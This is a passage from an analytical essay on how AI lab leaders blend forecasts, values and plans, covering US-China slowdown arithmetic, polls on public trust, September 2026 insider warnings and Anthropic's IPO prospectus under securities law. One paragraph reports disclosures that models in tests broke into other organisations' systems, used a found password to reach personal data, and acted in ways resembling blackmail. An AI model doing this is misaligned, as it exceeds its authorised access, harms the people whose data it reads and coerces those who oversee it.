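| 100% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 32 months | 16 months |
| 50% | Indefinitely | No fixed limit |

If China continues at full speed, American labs can't gain more time by slowing down than their lead over Chinese labs. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would therefore require a lead at least that long, or a slowdown in China as well. This makes China's speed more important than almost anything else in his plan. Chinese labs' reliance on American chips and models might slow them down even without an agreement.

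Chip controls, which Amodei has asked for all year, could help by reducing *c*. But they may also make an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese officials could reasonably ask what they would gain from a deal meant to keep them behind. In his September essay, Amodei urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and within two days Beijing had dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

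Amodei compared a speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. ABC News reported that he ranked a speed limit as harder to achieve than a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI or joint testing before release. An agreement that froze an American lead in a technology he expects to dominate military power would offer China much less than those treaties offered either superpower. China might find it more attractive if it came with access to chips for hospitals and factories, though Amodei has wanted to deny China advanced chips altogether.

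It is also unclear how bad a Chinese lead would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh those factors. Amodei could answer that a small lead might grow quickly once AI does most AI research. That would be a reason to worry more about falling behind, but also about going fast, since the same process is the first danger he named in September.

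## What the mixing does to public trust

When the heads of the leading labs called for slower AI development in September 2026, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of US adults held this view in February. In a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent agreed, with majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent). Only 8 percent thought AI was moving too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

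The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 17 percent of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade, while 42 percent expect a negative one. Semafor reported that in a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, and only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The last figure comes closest to measuring trust in the labs, but the question was about businesses in general. It doesn't show how many people believe what lab executives say about the future.

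### What polls can't show

None of these polls shows that people distrust the labs because the labs conflate forecasts, value judgements and plans. People have many other reasons to be wary of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs and a slight majority say it is developing faster than they expected. People can have these worries without having read a lab's charter or an executive's essay.

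The timing also counts slightly against the idea that inevitability claims alarm the public. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). OpenAI argued in 2023 that superintelligence would be hard to stop, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT that year, and the pause letter made headlines. Altman, Amodei and Mechanize published their most sweeping essays in 2024 and 2025, when concern was flat. But concern about AI is different from distrust of the people who make it, and concern might have fallen without the essays.

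People can also use AI more while distrusting it. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). A lab that looks only at its sales could easily miss a loss of trust.

### Evidence from experiments on other subjects

An experiment could separate the effect of conflation from these other causes. Researchers could show each person one of three versions of a company's announcement. In the first, the company would call its next model inevitable; in the second, it would give a probability that somebody will build such a model; and in the third, it would say that it plans to build the model but could decide not to. They would then ask whether people trusted the company, wanted more regulation and would write to a legislator about it. With 500 people reading each version, the difference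 between any two would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

The studies of restrictions described earlier, though on other subjects, offer some indirect evidence. People in them tended to accept a restriction that was certain. If people respond to AI the same way, a lab that calls superintelligence inevitable could weaken opposition without gaining anyone's trust. If a poll then found less opposition, the lab might overestimate its own reputation.

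Polls on AI only partly support this. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that Americans are anxious about AI "even as they see its expansion as all but inevitable". Yet 65 percent of people in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Apparently, people can expect AI to spread and still want it regulated.

Audiences seem to find a speaker more credible when the message goes against the speaker's interests. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. This finding is hard to apply to AI executives because people disagree about whether warning of catastrophe costs a lab money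 or earns it.

Telling the audience about a conflict of interest may not help much. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, while those who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about $20. When advisers had to disclose this incentive, they suggested about $24, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. So readers who know that an executive profits from AI may still need a forecast from somebody who doesn't.

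### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure" (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

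Two senior researchers still at Anthropic then supported some of Coxon's claims (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

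Hubinger's forecast is clearer than nearly everything the labs have published about catastrophe, because it gives a minimum probability and a time limit, and he presents it as his own. Coxon mixed value judgements and forecasts more. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is a value judgement, while "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything" is a forecast with neither a probability nor a date. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon didn't tell people what to do about the risks he described. That is a reasonable request, but a warning can be useful without a plan, and people who see a danger should report it even if they can't fix it.

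There are good reasons to think the warnings are candid. Hubinger and Marks were agreeing with a man who had just publicly criticised their employer, and a marketing department would not choose to publish "we don't have a plan". Hubinger's figure wasn't unusual either. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

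The same words can also sound like a threat, because the speaker's employer is building the thing he is warning about. Nobody blames an astronomer for saying there is a 10 percent chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. But if the owner of a dam says there is a 10 percent chance that it will burst, and keeps filling it, the people who live below will be angry as well as afraid, because they have heard both a forecast and a plan. Marks explained that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, but the public still has no say in that decision.

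Whether Hubinger is more like the astronomer or the dam owner depends on how far the risk would fall if Anthropic stopped, which he didn't say. If it would stay at 10 percent, he is describing a danger that comes mostly from others, but if it would fall to 5 percent, half the danger comes from his own company's plans. This is probably the most plausible way conflation could damage trust, since readers who can't tell how much the speaker controls will rely on what they already think of the company.

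It is unclear whether the warnings changed public opinion. The share saying AI was moving too fast was almost the same in February and late September (63 and 64 percent), but the two polls treated undecided people differently. In February, 16 percent said they were not sure, but in September almost everyone chose one of the three speeds. Among people who chose a speed, about 75 percent said "too fast" in February and 66 percent in September. Neither comparison shows a clear rise, though a different question might have shown one.

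### Warnings as advertising

Many commentators thought the warnings were advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is hugely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued more cautiously that such warnings can also promote the technology's power. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, saw a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic.

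The most detailed version, The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, came before September. It notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. A technology that could end civilization must be extremely powerful, which appeals to investors. A company that worries about it looks like the responsible one to back, and mentioning China makes backing it feel patriotic.

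The 17 days are weak evidence. A company that publishes a prominent warning every two months will have published one in the 17 days before about 28 percent of its funding rounds, even if the two are unrelated. The argument about investors is better, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. If a lab would warn of extinction almost as readily when the danger was small, its warning is weak evidence of danger, and readers should look for other evidence rather than conclude that the danger is small.

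The New Republic also complains that Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, were too modest for someone who believed AI might destabilise civilization within a year or two. This was a fair objection to the January essay, but it is much weaker against his calls in the autumn for legal limits on the pace of development.

The same article criticises the AI industry for letting "inevitability" replace politics, but makes an inevitability claim itself. It says that even if the people building AI wanted to stop, "the system cannot allow it", because staff would leave, investors would sue and China would continue regardless. This is close to what the labs said in 2023. It also gives the labs an excuse, since a company that cannot stop can hardly deserve blame for continuing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed some of their training without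 collapsing.

Defenders of the labs reply that warnings invite regulation and cost money. Even Lennard (2026), who is very critical of the executives, noted in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, rejects the charge of hypocrisy, arguing that Anthropic "paid a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions in the spring of 2026.

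Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for a principle. It refused terms that would have let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The dispute doesn't show that warning of extinction loses the company money, because Anthropic lost this business by refusing a customer's terms.

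The two sides are partly talking about different warnings. Some warnings also promote the product, such as "Our models may soon outperform every human expert." Others, such as "We don't know how to make our models safe," give customers a reason to wait and legislators a reason to act. Critics have a stronger case about the first kind. Most of what Hubinger and Marks wrote belongs to the second, as does Coxon's claim that the labs are irresponsible.

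Lennard's main objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes, and points to growing opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms. The AP-NORC poll, conducted about two weeks after the warnings, gives little sign that either worry had displaced the other. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting American workers. The warnings could still distract Congress, because legislators don't have time to address every worry voters have.

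### A mission and a prospectus

On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the public. A company writes a prospectus for people deciding whether to buy its shares, and they can sue if it misleads them. This makes it useful to compare with charters and essays, which carry much less legal risk.

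On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Like OpenAI's mission, this assumes that the company should develop AI and addresses only how. Later in the filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

| | Purpose on the cover | Warning in the prospectus | Hubinger's post |
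|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Goal | Forecast | Forecast |
| Probability | None | "could" | Above 10 percent within a decade |
| Legal risk if it misleads investors | Small, because it is too general to prove false | Large | Small |

The document with the greatest legal risk is less exact about the danger than a social media post. Nolan points out that Amodei, the company's chief executive, has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, so a figure was available.

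The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It includes warnings about retaining staff and about models that take harmful actions without human intervention. A list that long does little to help readers tell which risks the company considers likely.

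Anthropic was much more specific about what had already happened. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that one had used a password it found to get administrator access and read someone's personal information. It also wrote that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It was similarly specific about the limits of insurance, warning that even the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

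Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, which could lead to accidents and regulation and "could adversely affect our business" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The law asks companies to describe risks to the investment, so this wording is not evidence that Anthropic cares more about its shares than about people, even though harm to the business seems a strange concern if the accident is human extinction.

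Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down the danger to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He also takes the filing to mean that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it will lose to its rivals. In a September essay, Amodei had described the same process as a reason to slow down. The two positions are compatible, because a company can intend to do something dangerous slowly and carefully. But investors who read only the filing and citizens who read only the essay would form quite different ideas of what Anthropic intends.

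### How the law treats forecasts

US securities law distinguishes between facts and "forward-looking statements", which include financial projections and a company's plans. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many such statements from private lawsuits. A listed company is generally protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the person suing can't prove that the company knew it was false.

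Congress excluded statements made in connection with an IPO from this protection. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no record of public filings for investors to compare with its promises. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over an important false or misleading claim in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

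A forecast can be wrong without being illegal. Courts have long held that specific warnings next to a forecast can stop it from being misleading, even where the 1995 act doesn't apply. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, if a lab writes "we believe our next model will double the speed of our research" when its own tests point to a 10 percent gain, it may be liable even if an executive sincerely believes the larger figure. Voluntary essays would be a lot more informative if their writers also disclosed the important facts behind their opinions.

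Companies also can't safely present a past event as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as a risk when it had already happened. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to list its models' break-ins as events and not just as risks.

Liability therefore leads companies to separate facts from forecasts more clearly, but it does less to clarify the other distinctions. These rules generally don't require a company to estimate the probability of extinction, and lawyers could later compare any estimate with internal emails. Saying that AI "could" cause extinction is much safer. Courts also tend to treat vague praise and lofty aims as "puffery" that no reasonable investor relies on, so a mission to benefit humanity is legally safer than a prediction of how much anyone will benefit.

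The warning in Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company considered the risk worth disclosing, but not how likely its directors think it is. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that warnings had long been an easy form of branding for Anthropic, whereas risk factors in a prospectus are statements made under legal liability. This is true, but the liability mostly punishes a company for leaving a danger out. Investors who have read that AI might kill everyone will find it hard to claim later that they weren't warned, so lawyers have a reason to include even remote dangers. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock warning about the collapse of civilization before the real warning appeared.

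The law seems to improve how companies state plans. When Anthropic announced its first confidential filing in June, SEC rules limited what it could say. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the filing "gives us the option to go public after the SEC completes its review", and that the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors. A reader can see that the company hasn't decided, that the SEC has to act first, and that the plan could change. Labs usually write that a new model is coming, but they could describe it the same way: "We have started training. This gives us the option to release the model after outside evaluators complete their review."

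The pressure is strongest when a company first offers shares to the public. Once its shares are listed, many of its forecasts can qualify for the 1995 act's protection if it attaches suitable warnings, though these warnings may become boilerplate that nobody reads.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. He writes that railway manias gave investors the prospectus, and that AI needs a second one for the public. The idea has some merit, because a public prospectus could include information that the investors' version leaves out, such as the probability of a catastrophe with and without the company's participation. But it would be hard to enforce. People who bought Anthropic's shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the prospectus misled them, but people who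 never bought any have no claim under it, even if a forecast about AI affected what they studied or how they voted.
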